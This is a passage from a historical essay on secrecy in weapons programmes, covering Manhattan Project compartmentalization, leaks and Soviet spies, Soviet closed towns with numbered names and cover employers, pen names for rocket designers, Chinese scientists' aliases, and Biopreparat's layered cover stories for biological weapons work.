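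In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed on what information the Chicago laboratory and Los Alamos could share. It had to benefit the work at both places. The agreement named the people who could exchange it and barred them from sharing anything about production reactors, weapons or timetables. The most sensitive matters could be discussed only when Oppenheimer or a chosen group leader visited Chicago. Such a rule also hides staff, because a chemist in Chicago who never talks to anyone at Los Alamos has little chance to learn who works there.

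Inside Los Alamos, Oppenheimer let anyone read the written reports that would help their work, and he left conversation unregulated apart from urging people to think before they spoke. Groves complained that the weekly colloquium covered too much of the project. Oppenheimer answered that it was good for morale, and they compromised by admitting the scientific staff but not the technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from Chicago and Oak Ridge, although the bomb designers needed both.

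Several scientists thought the rule slowed the work. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, partly because the policy depressed him, and compared working under it to doing a very hard job with "three hands tied behind your back". Szilard told a congressional committee after the war that the project could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. He thought its scientists were slow to realize they could separate enough uranium-235 because the two facts that would have shown this were known in different compartments. Groves, however, thought the rule made people more efficient by keeping them to their own jobs.

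Neither man was a neutral witness, and nobody can run the project again without compartmentalization to measure the difference. James Franck, a German-born physicist who disliked the policy, may be the most useful witness. In September 1945 he conceded that the Army had to be unrelenting, but said that the policy had wasted talent and precious time. The strongest sign that it did some harm is that Groves, who thought secrecy and efficiency went together, let the colloquium continue at the laboratory with the hardest scientific problems.

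### What got out

Groves commissioned an official history in late 1944. It grew to thirty-six volumes, and his staff made only a handful of copies. The government has since put all the volumes online, with some passages still blacked out, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*. The volume on security, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, has the fullest count of leaks. Agents had investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information since September 1943, and had taken corrective action in more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling secret material. They also handled about 100 suspected cases of espionage and about 200 of sabotage.

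If the count ran to the end of 1945, it averages more than 50 leaks a month. Most seem to have been careless remarks, and agents usually reprimanded the employee and mentioned the Espionage Act. The figure depends partly on how hard the agents looked, and it leaves out leaks they never heard about. At Los Alamos alone, nightly patrols picked up about thirty documents a week that scientists had forgotten to lock away.

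Some of the suspected leaks were false alarms. In 1943 several Protestant clergymen in the South preached sermons that contrasted the devastating energy in a little uranium-235 with the infinitely greater power of God. Agents traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless. Newspapers and magazines had discussed fission freely before the war, so a reference to uranium was poor evidence that the speaker knew anything secret. Agents still had to investigate, because until they found the source they couldn't tell whether the information came from an old magazine article or a careless physicist.

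The project's staff read some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines to keep the subject out of print. The voluntary censorship that began in June 1943 worked fairly well, but it failed several times late that year. A *Washington Post* columnist wrote that a Senate committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State, one of the largest ever built from scratch. The Spokane *Spokesman-Review* ran the item the same day, and the wire services soon picked it up. Around the same time, several Tennessee papers quoted the head of the state's draft administration as saying that the state was secretly producing "a weapon that possibly might be the one to end the war". The Office of Censorship had both stories withdrawn before they spread widely.

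Both stories appeared without a scientist having to talk. The first came out of a Senate inquiry into spending, and the second came from an official whose office decided which men could stay out of the Army. Large projects need money and draft exemptions for their workers, and the people who handle those matters are not bound by a laboratory's rules. Neither story mentioned physicists, so a reader would have needed other evidence, such as Fermi's absence from his usual work, to connect a building site in Washington State with atomic research.

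### The public, Berlin and Moscow

The cover succeeded in keeping the project's purpose from the American public until August 1945, though many people knew part of the story. Residents of Santa Fe knew there was a site, workers at Oak Ridge knew there was a plant, and editors knew the government did not want atomic energy in the papers. Few had any reason to connect these facts, and most assumed that wartime secrecy was proper. When Congressman Albert Engel heard rumours of waste and demanded to see the plants in February 1945, the Army persuaded him to wait. Five members of the House, including Engel, spent two days at Oak Ridge that May and returned ready to support the budget.

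How well the project hid from German intelligence is harder to judge. Early in 1944 its military committee reported that it had discovered no Axis espionage against the bomb, apart from some suspicious indications. But the same counterintelligence service had missed the most important Soviet sources, so its failure to find German ones is weak evidence that there were none. The Farm Hall recordings are better evidence, because they show that when Heisenberg heard about Hiroshima, he guessed that an amateur had bluffed the Americans. He would hardly have thought so if a German agent had reported from Los Alamos.

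But this does not show that the boxes and the numbered licences kept the Germans out, because no determined German search tested them. If a German officer had used Peierls's method on American universities, the assumed names and addresses would have hindered him only once he tried to find out where the missing people had gone.

Soviet intelligence did search, starting with people already inside. In October 1942 a leading Communist on the West Coast advised a party member at Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory to keep his job there to learn about the secret work. He and others passed information to party members, who gave it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. Counterintelligence officers broke up this group in 1943, but less than a year later another Berkeley scientist was meeting Soviet consular officials. He told them about the reactor process, some chemical data and the British scientists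 who had recently arrived. Assumed names and false job titles could not hide newcomers from colleagues who saw them arrive.

The source at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago was Clarence Hiskey, a chemist with a long record of Communist activity. *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (Klehr and Haynes, 2023) reconstructs his case from FBI files and Russian documents. His contact was Arthur Adams, a Soviet military intelligence officer who lived in the United States under a false Canadian identity. Adams had his own cover employer, Technological Laboratories, a New York firm that apparently never did any business. In June 1944 Moscow received a letter in which Adams reported a bomb made with uranium and plutonium, named Fermi and Oppenheimer among the six famous physicists in charge, and said there were plants in New Mexico and Mississippi. He credited the information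 to "a highly qualified specialist", who may have been Hiskey.

The letter shows that compartmentalization could protect little once a source was inside the project. The writer wrongly placed a plant in Mississippi, an error that a source in Chicago had little reason to catch. But he had the names of two leaders whom the Army was sending around the country under aliases, the right state for their laboratory and the purpose of the work. A foreign analyst could not have learned as much by counting missing physicists.

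The Army called Hiskey up as a reserve officer and posted him to a base in Canada near the Arctic Circle. His call-up served as a cover story, since anyone who asked about him would have heard that he had gone into the Army, as millions of other men had. An investigator searched his luggage on the way to the base and found seven pages of top-secret notes. The Army confiscated them quietly and did not prosecute him, because a trial would have drawn attention to the project.

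Two scientists at Los Alamos spied for the Soviet Union without knowing about each other. Fuchs, who came with the British mission, supplied detailed information on the bomb's design. Theodore Hall, who had graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, supplied data on implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the metal with explosives. His material also independently confirmed what Fuchs had reported. Oppenheimer's open discussions probably let both men learn more than they would have under Groves's rule, but the stricter sites at Berkeley and Chicago also leaked.

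Security officers were right to look for Communist sympathizers, but left-wing ties were a poor indicator of spying. In October 1943 they recommended dismissing both Serbers as committed Communists, and Oppenheimer apparently vouched for them. Nobody has shown that either was a spy. Left-wing friends were common among American scientists who had been young in the 1930s, so most people with such ties were innocent, and dismissing them all would have meant losing Oppenheimer too. The official history nevertheless concluded that prompt action had kept any substantial amount of information from reaching spies. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) dates that conclusion to 1944, while a New York Times story reposted in *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (Batvinis, 2014) dates the secret report to December 1945. The conclusion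 was wrong on either date, and the British did not arrest Fuchs until 1950.

The large staff made the project harder to keep secret. In a hypothetical example, one person in a thousand would report to a foreign power, with each person deciding independently.

- With a staff of 100, the chance of at least one informant is about 10%.
- With a staff of 5,000, it is more than 99%.

Background checks lower the rate of informants, and recruiters who work through political friendships raise it in some groups, so the real figures could differ a good deal. Still, a project that needs thousands of people should expect an informant. Hidden addresses and assumed names do not prevent this, and can only keep the secret from those who have nobody inside. On 24 July 1945, at the Potsdam conference, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin, whose agents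 had been reporting on it for years, urged him to make good use of it.

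## 1943–1988: Numbered towns and changed names in the Soviet and Chinese programmes

When Truman spoke to Stalin at Potsdam, the Soviet project's main laboratory, Kurchatov's group in Moscow, was two years old. Its name, Laboratory No. 2 of the Academy of Sciences, did not reveal its purpose. After Hiroshima, Stalin put the work under a Special Committee headed by Beria, and a new First Chief Directorate built the plants. Groves had to hide his staff for about three years, but Soviet officials had to hide whole towns for more than forty, while children grew up in them, residents wrote to relatives and pension clerks asked where people had worked.

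### A different name for each correspondent

Soviet defence plants already had two sets of names, and the atomic project developed the practice further. According to Kuznetsov's *История атомного проекта* (2009), a history of the atomic plants in the Urals, a plant's true name, such as Plant No. 817, appeared in government documents and in top-secret letters that couriers carried to the Directorate. For everything else the plant used cover names, usually one for neighbours, local offices and workers' identity papers and another for suppliers, railways and banks. Officials used these names, and changed them from time to time, to mislead an enemy about a plant's real name, purpose, location and ministry.

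| | Plant 817 | Plant 813 | Plant 814 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town's name today | Ozersk | Novouralsk | Lesnoy |
| Early name for suppliers | Base-10 | Base-5 | Base-9 |
| Name for suppliers from 1949 | South Ural Office of Glavgorstroi | Ural Technical Supply Base of Glavgorstroi | North Ural Warehouse of Glavgorstroi |
| Post-office boxes, 1951–1989 | 21, 49, 120, 1590, A-7564 | 318 | 131, R-6816 |
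| Residents' address from 1948 | Chelyabinsk-40 | Sverdlovsk-44 | Sverdlovsk-45 |

In February 1949 the Special Committee gave the First Chief Directorate the name Glavgorstroi, which sounded like a construction department. A factory would have seen nothing odd in an order for pipes or cement from a Glavgorstroi warehouse. For some months from December 1947, Plant 817 had also signed its unclassified letters "Military Unit 04219". The name suited a place with guards and barbed wire, and army units ordinarily went by numbers. On paper, the plants also moved to the Ministry of Chemical Industry in 1949 and to the new Ministry of Medium Machine Building in 1953.

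Physicists designed the bombs at KB-11 (Design Bureau No. 11) in the town of Sarov. Gateway to Russia's popular article *The Russian town of Sarov has changed its name 6 times* lists the town's names after 1946. The town was called Site 550, Base 112, the Volga Office of Glavgorstroi and Kremlev, and around 1960 it became Arzamas-75. The name best known abroad, Arzamas-16, came later.

Officials also replaced words that would have identified the work. From 1949, reports called plutonium-239 "ametil" and uranium-238 "kremnil", which resembles the Russian word for silicon. A chain reaction became "oxidation", and exposure to radiation became "fumigation". Doctors had to record radiation sickness as "vegetovascular dystonia of the second degree", a vague disorder of the nerves and circulation. This kept medical files from revealing where patients worked, but a doctor who read a file years later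 would not have known that the patient had been irradiated.

### What a resident could write

At first the atomic workers gave the nearest real place as the address on their letters, such as Kyshtym for Plant 817. Anyone who received a few of these letters could have found the plant on a map. In January 1948 officials replaced the place names with numbered post offices that nominally belonged to the regional capital. A letter to Ozersk was addressed to Chelyabinsk-40, followed by a real street and house number in the closed town. To a relative this looked like a district of Chelyabinsk.

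Staff could not tell their correspondents why the address had changed. The head of the post office had orders to send back any letter with an address in the wrong form, and offenders faced criminal charges for disclosing a state secret. At Chelyabinsk-70, which also designed weapons, the director told a meeting of the Communist youth league that the town now had a name, Snezhinsk. Some delighted residents wrote it on envelopes to their families, but all the letters came back with a strict warning not to use it.

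The Atomic Heritage Foundation interprets the number in these names as that of a post-office box. According to Kuznetsov, it was the number of a post office, and Yomiuri Shimbun's *ロシア核秘密都市概要* (1992), a set of notes by Japanese reporters who visited three of the towns, gives the same explanation. The distinction matters because a numbered post office with streets looked like an ordinary part of a city on an envelope, whereas the one box shared by thousands of people at Los Alamos looked strange as a private family's address. Practice may have varied, since Russian Life's *Life in a PO Box* (1996) reports that all mail for Tomsk-7, a plutonium town in Siberia that Russians called "post box", had to go to a single box.

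Post-box numbers were mainly used to hide the names of employers. From 1951 each atomic plant had one or more post-box addresses, whose numbers replaced its name in personnel files. Soviet workers had a labour book that listed every job they held, and the book of someone who moved to Plant 814 recorded a transfer to "Enterprise p/ya 131" (p/ya means post-office box). Passports, certificates and pension papers at Plant 817 had similar entries. Any clerk could see that the holder had done secret work, but other defence plants also used box numbers, so the entry was much weaker evidence of atomic work than the plant's name would have been.

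In January 1958 Plant 817 had fourteen box numbers as cover names, including Box 99 for its construction department and Box 179 for the department that supplied its workers with food and goods. From that October its personnel office used Box 21, while the office for the town's other services used Box 1590. An outsider would have had trouble seeing that these were all one employer, but anybody who learned which office used which box could have told the plant's staff from the shop assistants.

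New arrivals signed a promise not to disclose anything about the town or its plant, or to name nearby villages, rivers and lakes, since a landmark could give the location away. Those who left for good promised silence for 25 years. In the first years, according to Gateway to Russia's *5 facts about closed towns in the USSR & Russia*, specialists had to hand in their passports and could leave only for reasons such as a relative's death or urgent medical treatment. They declared their route in advance, and officials prepared a cover story for the journey. An order of January 1950 allowed some holidays outside the town and paid an extra half-salary to those who stayed in. Kuznetsov writes that in practice residents could not go away on holiday until 1954, and that they received permanent passes in 1957.

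*Atomized urbanism* (Siddiqi, 2021) traces the towns' physical isolation and evasive language to the Gulag, the Soviet system of labour camps. Prisoners and soldiers also built much of the atomic industry. About 250,000 builders worked on the Urals sites at the peak in 1947–1949, and the security services considered them the main danger because they moved on to other jobs when the work ended. To keep many of them under control, the state gave former prisoners, soldiers back from captivity and deported settlers two- or three-year contracts with Dalstroi, an Interior Ministry organisation in the far north-east that housed them apart from its other workers. A state without the power to send its former builders to Siberia would have had to rely on their promises of secrecy.

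Even under this regime, officials were sometimes careless with files. At one Urals construction site, a prisoner serving ten years worked for a long time in the office for secret documents. At several camp sites, prisoners worked as secretaries with access to telephones and paperwork.

### Vavilov's letters to Stalin

Soviet scientists outside the closed towns also needed permission to publish. In June 1947 the Council of Ministers issued a new list of state secrets, and a decree the next day set the punishments. Bukharin and Karpyuk, in *Academic science and secrecy in the late Stalin period*, compare it with the previous list, from 1926, under which a discovery was secret only if a state body declared it so. The new list covered unfinished research in every field of science, technology and the economy, as well as finished work not yet cleared for publication. Even classical philologists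 and specialists in Buddhism needed clearance.

In July 1947 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, stopped three journals from appearing in foreign languages, because they gave foreign intelligence services a full account of Soviet achievements. From September the journals no longer carried English abstracts either.

The Academy's figures for 1950 suggest that this broad rule did little to hide the atomic recruits among others who had stopped publishing, because it mainly silenced people in other fields. The Academy's publishing house produced 164% of the planned volume in physics and mathematics and 161% in chemistry, against 59% in literature and languages and 32% in economics and law. Percentages of a plan do not show how much physics the Academy printed or what subjects it covered. Still, physicists as a group had not stopped publishing, so an observer could have noticed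 if a particular physicist or subject disappeared.

Sergei Vavilov, a physicist and president of the Academy, thought the rules were damaging science. He was in a delicate position because his brother Nikolai, a biologist, had died in prison in 1943, and in March 1948 the atomic project put Sergei in charge of its research on cosmic rays, the fast particles that reach the Earth from space. A resolution that month had made all "large scientific works" in modern physics secret, but it was unclear which works counted as large.

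Vavilov wrote to Stalin by hand that spring. Krivonosov (2000) published the letter from the Party's archives in *S.I. Vavilov's manuscript letter to Stalin* and observes that only the country's top leaders could settle such a question. Vavilov proposed that physicists withhold work with direct or imminent military uses, work important to basic equipment and industry, and work with important conclusions for medicine or agriculture. They could publish the rest. Soviet journals had published 18 reports on cosmic rays in 1946 and 1947, and about 20 more were ready, none of them secret by his criteria.

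He argued mainly that secrecy would make Soviet physicists lose credit for their discoveries. Many countries studied cosmic rays by the same methods, so several groups tended to make each discovery within a few months of one another. The Americans would still find any result the Soviets kept secret, while Soviet colleagues would be denied the data and mistakes would be protected from criticism.

Vavilov had also been reading foreign journals much as Flerov had. He told Stalin that the Americans, British, French and Italians published their cosmic-ray results promptly but undoubtedly held back most work on how the rays split uranium and thorium. The pattern showed him which research those countries kept secret. He did not have to guess whether they had secret programmes, because by 1948 everyone knew about the American bomb.

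Bukharin and Karpyuk also print an undated draft of another letter to Stalin. They think Vavilov wrote it after the first letter had no effect. In it he asked for a committee of leading experts to decide which papers on nuclei and cosmic rays could be published, and guessed that foreign governments had such committees. Breit's committee had worked in a similar way in America from 1940, although the government had not set it up.

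There is no sign that Stalin agreed, but the Academy gradually won some control over the details. By 1951 an expert had to certify that a manuscript contained only finished research, no forbidden data and no references to secret publications. A scientist with secret work could therefore publish a harmless paper as long as it did not refer to that work. At a meeting that August, editors argued over whether authors should also sign a statement accepting full responsibility for protecting state secrets. One participant said that such a statement would protect nobody, and another that it would "kill the author for his flippancy". The final instruction only required authors to confirm in writing that they knew the 1947 list. Institutes in the humanities and social sciences could themselves clear work that used no restricted material, but physicists still needed the expert's certificate.

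### Professor Sergeev and Professor Petrovich

The Soviet state publicised its rocket programme's achievements because it wanted the world to admire them, but it hid the designers. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said in 1958 that publishing their names or pictures would expose them to enemy agents. *Soviet rocket man was known in West* (Siddiqi, 2008), an article in a space magazine, reports that the press referred to Sergei Korolev only as the "Chief Designer". Korolev led the design of the rockets that launched the first satellite and the first cosmonaut.

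Korolev still published regularly. In December 1957, weeks after the first two Sputniks, the Party newspaper *Pravda* printed an article by "Professor K. Sergeev", a pen name made from the initial of Korolev's surname and his first name, Sergei. Valentin Petrovich Glushko, who designed the engines, similarly became "Professor G. V. Petrovich". The pen names would have meant nothing to ordinary readers, but anyone who already suspected Korolev or Glushko could have quickly checked the guess.

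Korolev's articles as Sergeev were general, but they usually anticipated what the programme would do the following year, so a careful reader could tell that the author was well informed. Glushko wrote for the Academy's official journal and about the history of rocketry, especially the Leningrad laboratory where he had trained. Western analysts searched those articles for technical details of the Sputniks and later rockets. Korolev could still publish under his own name in September 1957, so a reader who kept lists of authors could have noticed his name disappear just before Sergeev's appeared.

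Two other scientists, Leonid Sedov, who worked on gas dynamics, and Anatoly Blagonravov, a specialist in machines, often travelled abroad to represent the programme. Western newspapers quoted them as its leaders, though both had only marginal roles. The Soviet journalist Yaroslav Golovanov later wrote that the secrecy pledges such spokesmen had signed left them able to utter "only banalities". They were still effective decoys, because foreign reporters wanted someone to quote. In April 1961, the month of the first manned flight, the CIA thought that a commission under the Academy of Sciences directed the programme. The Soviets had used the commission to publicise their part in an international scientific year. Some newspapers still called Sedov the father of Sputnik in 1968, two years after Moscow had made Korolev's name public.

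Information about Korolev had been reaching the West in pieces for years. Most of what the CIA knew about Soviet rocketry in the 1950s came from German specialists who had worked on it and then gone home. In 1960 a CIA report relayed their opinion that the most talented designer at one institute was a Colonel Sergei P. Korolev. The agency knew that he was a chief designer in 1951 but not what he had done since. In September 1961 Grigory Tokaty, a Soviet officer who had defected to Britain, told a London audience that Korolev was one of the designers behind Sputnik and the manned Vostok capsules. Few people took notice. Tokaty also exaggerated his own part in Soviet rocketry, which was a fair reason to doubt him.

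The best identification came from a library. In 1964 analysts at the Library of Congress in Washington studied thirty years of openly published Russian writing on rockets. One book, which had passed the Soviet censors in 1962, contained an essay about Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a pioneer of the theory of space travel. The author, Mikhail Arlazorov, left out the Chief Designer's name but told several stories about him. The analysts worked through them like this:

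- The Chief Designer had given a paper at a Moscow conference in 1935. The list of speakers had appeared in print at the time.
- He had been the best engineer in a rocket group called GIRD in the early 1930s, and had sent Tsiolkovsky his recent book. The analysts found only two major Soviet books on rocketry from 1934 and 1935, one by Mikhail Tikhonravov and one by Korolev.
- Tsiolkovsky had asked the group for the author's address, so he did not know him personally. Newspapers from the 1930s showed that he had met Tikhonravov and exchanged letters with him.

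That left Korolev, who had also spoken at the conference. The analysts checked this answer against several hundred other publications and found nothing that contradicted it.

Each story was harmless by itself, and the censor had made the obvious check that the name was missing. Catching the problem would have meant comparing the essay with conference programmes, book catalogues and newspapers from before the war, when nobody had any reason to hide Korolev. The state could stop him from signing new work, but foreign libraries already had his earlier work.

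Before Korolev died on 14 January 1966, the *New York Times* had identified him and Glushko as the leading designers, and *Fortune* had named him as the Chief Designer eight days before his death. Moscow confirmed his role after he died. Siddiqi finds that his name had been closely guarded inside the Soviet Union, so the pen names worked much better on the Soviet public than on foreign analysts. They also left officials abroad unsure how to behave. James Webb, the head of NASA, decided not to send condolences to Blagonravov because nobody knew how he and Korolev had been connected. Glushko's identity became public in 1971, while he was still working, which was very unusual for a Soviet weapons designer.

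### A new name for daily life

China's bomb project, which tested its first weapon in 1964, is said to have gone further in hiding some of its scientists. The physicist Wang Ganchang is commonly said to have lived as "Wang Jing" for about 17 years from the early 1960s. Deng Jiaxian, who worked on the bomb's design, dropped out of public life, and the name of Yu Min, a hydrogen bomb theorist, stayed secret into the 1980s. These accounts come mostly from tributes, where a longer and more complete sacrifice makes a better story, so the exact dates should be treated with some caution.

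If the account of Wang is right, he used his new name in everyday life. Bohr used "Nicholas Baker" for travel and letters, as Indian weapons scientists would later use assumed names, and Korolev used "Sergeev" only in print. An everyday name can keep neighbours, junior colleagues and clerks from connecting a man with his reputation, provided they have never met him. But physicists abroad who knew Wang's work could still have noticed that he had stopped publishing. Deng was younger and had published less, so foreign colleagues had less reason to notice his absence.

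### Numbers that anyone could collect

The Soviet system needed regular names so that postmen could deliver letters to Sverdlovsk-45 and payroll offices knew which box paid whom. But regular names can also help an outsider. Somebody who discovered that one "office of Glavgorstroi" was an atomic plant could have searched invoices for the others. The name of a regional capital followed by a number became a similar clue, and anyone who knew what Krasnoyarsk-26 was would have looked hard at Krasnoyarsk-45. Reut (2014), in *The Double Name Use in Siberia Closed Cities in 1950*, pairs Krasnoyarsk-26 with Zheleznogorsk, Tomsk-7 with Seversk and Krasnoyarsk-45 with Zelenogorsk.

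Gaps in a numbered series are also informative. In an invented example, a regional capital has post offices numbered up to 60, and the public directory lists all of them except 44 and 45. One gap would mean little, because some numbers go missing when a branch closes. Two adjacent gaps, together with letters bearing the missing numbers, would suggest that officials had set both numbers aside at the same time. Sverdlovsk-44 and Sverdlovsk-45 did receive their numbers in the same 1948 change.

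An analyst could not use the few leaked box numbers to estimate how many secret employers there were, because the ministry gave one plant many numbers out of order. The standard method assumes that officials hand out numbers in order from 1 and that the leaks are random. The estimate is the highest number seen, plus that number divided by how many numbers were seen, minus one. For Boxes 21, 49, 99, 120 and 179 this gives 179 + 179/5 − 1, or about 214 employers. But all five boxes belonged to Plant 817 at one time or another, and so did Box 1590.

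It later gave up some of that protection. In 1966 Plant 817 became Enterprise A-7564, and from January 1967 the atomic ministry followed a single national system of cover names. Nobody could tell from a letter and four digits how many codes existed, but A-7564 stayed in use until 1989, so anyone collecting invoices could have put two decades of purchases under one label. The earlier habit of changing names every few years had made this harder, but it had also caused more confusion for the plant and its suppliers.

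Ivan Tkachenko, a general who represented the Council of Ministers at Plant 817, had holiday parades banned there because spies might count the marchers and work out the size of the staff, and from that the plant's capacity. The reasoning was sound enough, and Groves's officers had treated the population of Los Alamos as a secret for the same reason. Kuznetsov cites the ban as an example of excess by a general who saw spies everywhere, and he may be right that nobody was counting.

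The census posed the same problem on a national scale. Officials kept the closed towns off maps and out of published lists of towns, but if they had counted the inhabitants only in the national total, anyone could have found the secret population by subtracting the local figures. *Архипелаг «ЗАТО»* (1997) reports that until 1994 officials "smeared" these people over the rest of the country in the published figures. By then there were 47 closed settlements, ten under the atomic ministry and 37 under the Ministry of Defence, with about 1.5 million inhabitants in all. Spread evenly over a Russian population of nearly 150 million, they would have added about 1% to each place, too little for a reader to notice.

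Foreign intelligence services could find the towns more directly, by photographing them from the air. The Soviet authorities banned flights over the atomic plants, but American U-2 spy planes crossed the country at great height until missiles brought one down near Sverdlovsk in May 1960. Aerial photographs showed a town and its reactors whatever its postal address, and recognising one town could help with recognising the next. The Japanese reporters who visited three of the plutonium towns in 1992 found that they looked much alike, because the same institute had planned all three. To learn who lived in a town, a foreign service still needed a defector, a letter or a carelessly written book.

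## 1973–1992: Soviet biological weapons work inside civilian institutes

By the 1950s it was public knowledge that the Soviet Union made nuclear weapons, so the closed towns only had to hide where the work was done and who did it. With biological weapons, the Soviet Union had to hide that the programme existed at all after April 1972, when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that bans developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. The Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of the programme at the end of 1971, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014). *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) gives the need to hide the programme's existence as the reason it was classified even more highly than the nuclear one.

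A new closed town full of microbiologists would have raised questions about Soviet compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The army's own institutes at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk stayed closed to outsiders, and the army tested weapons on an island in the Aral Sea. But much of the new research, which depended on genetic engineering, went to organisations that operated openly as civilian bodies. The best known was Biopreparat, a state agency that officially developed drugs and vaccines. Its scientists had ordinary job titles, and they could name their employer and publish papers.

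The United States and the Soviet Union had cut on-site checks from the British draft of the Biological Weapons Convention, so at first the institutes' cover had to convince only neighbours, colleagues and foreign intelligence services, not inspectors.

### A real employer

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo and wanted money for biology, was among those who pushed for the programme. He knew that Soviet genetics lagged far behind the West's. Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, which kept real genetics out of Soviet teaching for a generation. A few directors of physics and chemistry institutes had protected geneticists by hiring them under false pretences, and a leading institute of molecular genetics grew out of Kurchatov's atomic institute. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that nobody would pay for ten new medicines but that one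 weapon would bring full support, though Zilinskas allows that the remark may be apocryphal. Nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed for a history of the programme thought Ovchinnikov had done the most to win over the leadership.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who later ran one of the institutes, heard from friends that Ovchinnikov had modelled his proposal on a physicist's 1938 memorandum to Stalin about building nuclear weapons in secret cities. Pasechnik never read the proposal, and the date is probably wrong, since Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission only at the end of that year. If the story is otherwise right, the planners knew of the closed-city model but put much of the work in civilian institutes instead.

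A top-secret Soviet decree in 1971 gave military biotechnology high priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which General V. I. Ogarkov set up in 1973. A second decree, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry, which gave the country a legitimate reason to build microbiology institutes and hire people for them. In the 1980s Biopreparat had 25,000 employees and a budget of 100 million roubles a year, according to Urban's *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (1993). Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research and production sites across Biopreparat and the institutes of the defence, agriculture and health ministries.

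Biopreparat did business, unlike Arthur Adams's cover employer in wartime New York, which apparently did none. Rimmington's *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction* draws partly on interviews with British bioscience companies that dealt with Biopreparat. The subject also helped hide the weapons work, because fermenters can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb, and any laboratory that handles plague needs guards and strict rules about who goes in.

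### What each person heard

Soviet officials prepared a legend for every secret activity, and Biopreparat's had two layers over the truth.

| Who wanted to know | What they heard |
|---|---|
| Local people and casual visitors | The institute does civilian work |
| Officials who asked further, and many of the staff | The work is secret because it defends the country against germ warfare |
| Staff with the special "F" clearance | The work is for offensive weapons |

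About 15% of the work was civilian, partly so that there was something to show the neighbours. The defensive cover story was useful because it also explained the secrecy. Someone who had seen the guards would not believe that the institute was an ordinary vaccine laboratory, but could easily believe that it was a secret one protecting the country from American germs. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, gives the example of a provincial official who asks what a local institute does and is told that its research is defensive and therefore secret. The treaty allowed defensive research, so the official had no reason to be alarmed.

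This story also had real institutes behind it. The Soviet Union had a defensive programme, Problem 5, run by the health ministry's anti-plague system, an old public health network that tracked and studied dangerous diseases in the wild. The offensive programme against humans was code-named Ferment. Ferment scientists knew about Problem 5 because it was their cover, but Problem 5 scientists, except perhaps some directors, had not heard of Ferment. They could defend the cover story sincerely because it was true of their own work.

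Very few people at an institute had the F clearance. At Vector, the virus institute at Koltsovo in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff held it. If one person in a thousand would report to a foreign power, as in the earlier Manhattan Project example, the chance of at least one informant is about 98% among all 4,200 but only 3% among the 30. An informant from the other 4,170 might have reported vaccines and some secret defensive work, and a Western analyst would have had trouble telling that account from the truth. The whole programme was more exposed than one institute. If forty sites each had 30 cleared people, the chance of at least one informant among those 1,200 would be about 70%.

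Like the atomic plants, the institutes had post-box numbers, and the army directorate that ran the programme was Post Office Box A-1968. Biopreparat's Moscow headquarters was called the Main Directorate of the Council of Soviet Ministers. Two KGB departments in each institute handled security, kept the secret documents and controlled all communications.

Kanatjan Alibekov, an army doctor who became Biopreparat's first deputy chief in 1988, was a colonel but never wore his uniform. He later moved to America and shortened his name to Ken Alibek. In *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), he recalls having a cover identity as an ordinary scientist and two versions of the internal passport that every Soviet citizen carried, one identifying him as a civilian employee of Biopreparat and the other showing his military rank. He never talked to his driver about his meetings, though he supposed that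 the man drew his own conclusions from scraps of conversation. These details come from Alibek's own account, but they fit what other former staff have said about the system.

The same staff disagree about how much ordinary scientists understood. Zilinskas concludes that most of those working on Ferment did not know its ultimate purpose. Biopreparat scientists also say that nobody told them about the treaty, and when *Pravda* reported that it had come into force, it left out the articles that set out the ban. Igor Domaradskij, a plague specialist who headed Biopreparat's research council, scorned such claims, saying that you would need milk still wet on your lips not to understand what the work was for. Neither side is neutral, and those who say they didn't know are also denying blame. Complete ignorance is hard to believe, though, because all the scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed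 had to attend KGB briefings where officers told them that the United States was developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Even a technician who had never heard of the F clearance could have inferred the work's purpose.

### Papers from a weapons programme

Under the Academy's 1951 rule on expert certificates, scientists with secret work could still publish harmless papers. Much less is known about who cleared Biopreparat's papers or what they cut. The KGB departments controlled documents and communications, so a manuscript could hardly have left an institute without their knowledge. It is unclear whether their officers judged the science themselves or relied on the institute's specialists.

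It is easier to see how weapons research could produce publishable results. From 1983 to 1990 three institutes worked together on the bacteria that cause glanders and melioidosis, two animal diseases that can also infect people. Zilinskas describes who did what:

1. The anti-plague institute in Volgograd supplied the bacteria, efficient methods for growing them, and the antigens and antisera needed to study immunity. (Antigens are the parts of a microbe that the immune system recognises.)
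2. Biopreparat's institute at Lyubuchany made antibodies for purifying the antigens. With another Biopreparat institute, at Obolensk, it studied how each antigen affected immunity and how the bacteria caused disease.
3. Obolensk developed strains for weapons, recipes for drying them into powder, and pilot production.

A civilian vaccine project would need almost everything in the first two steps. A paper on which antigens provoke immunity would have been ordinary microbiology, and the scientists could have signed it with their real names and institutes. An expert applying the 1951 rule would have had to remove any mention of the joint project with Obolensk and all of the third step. This is inferred from the nature of the work, because the censors' decisions on these papers have not come to light.

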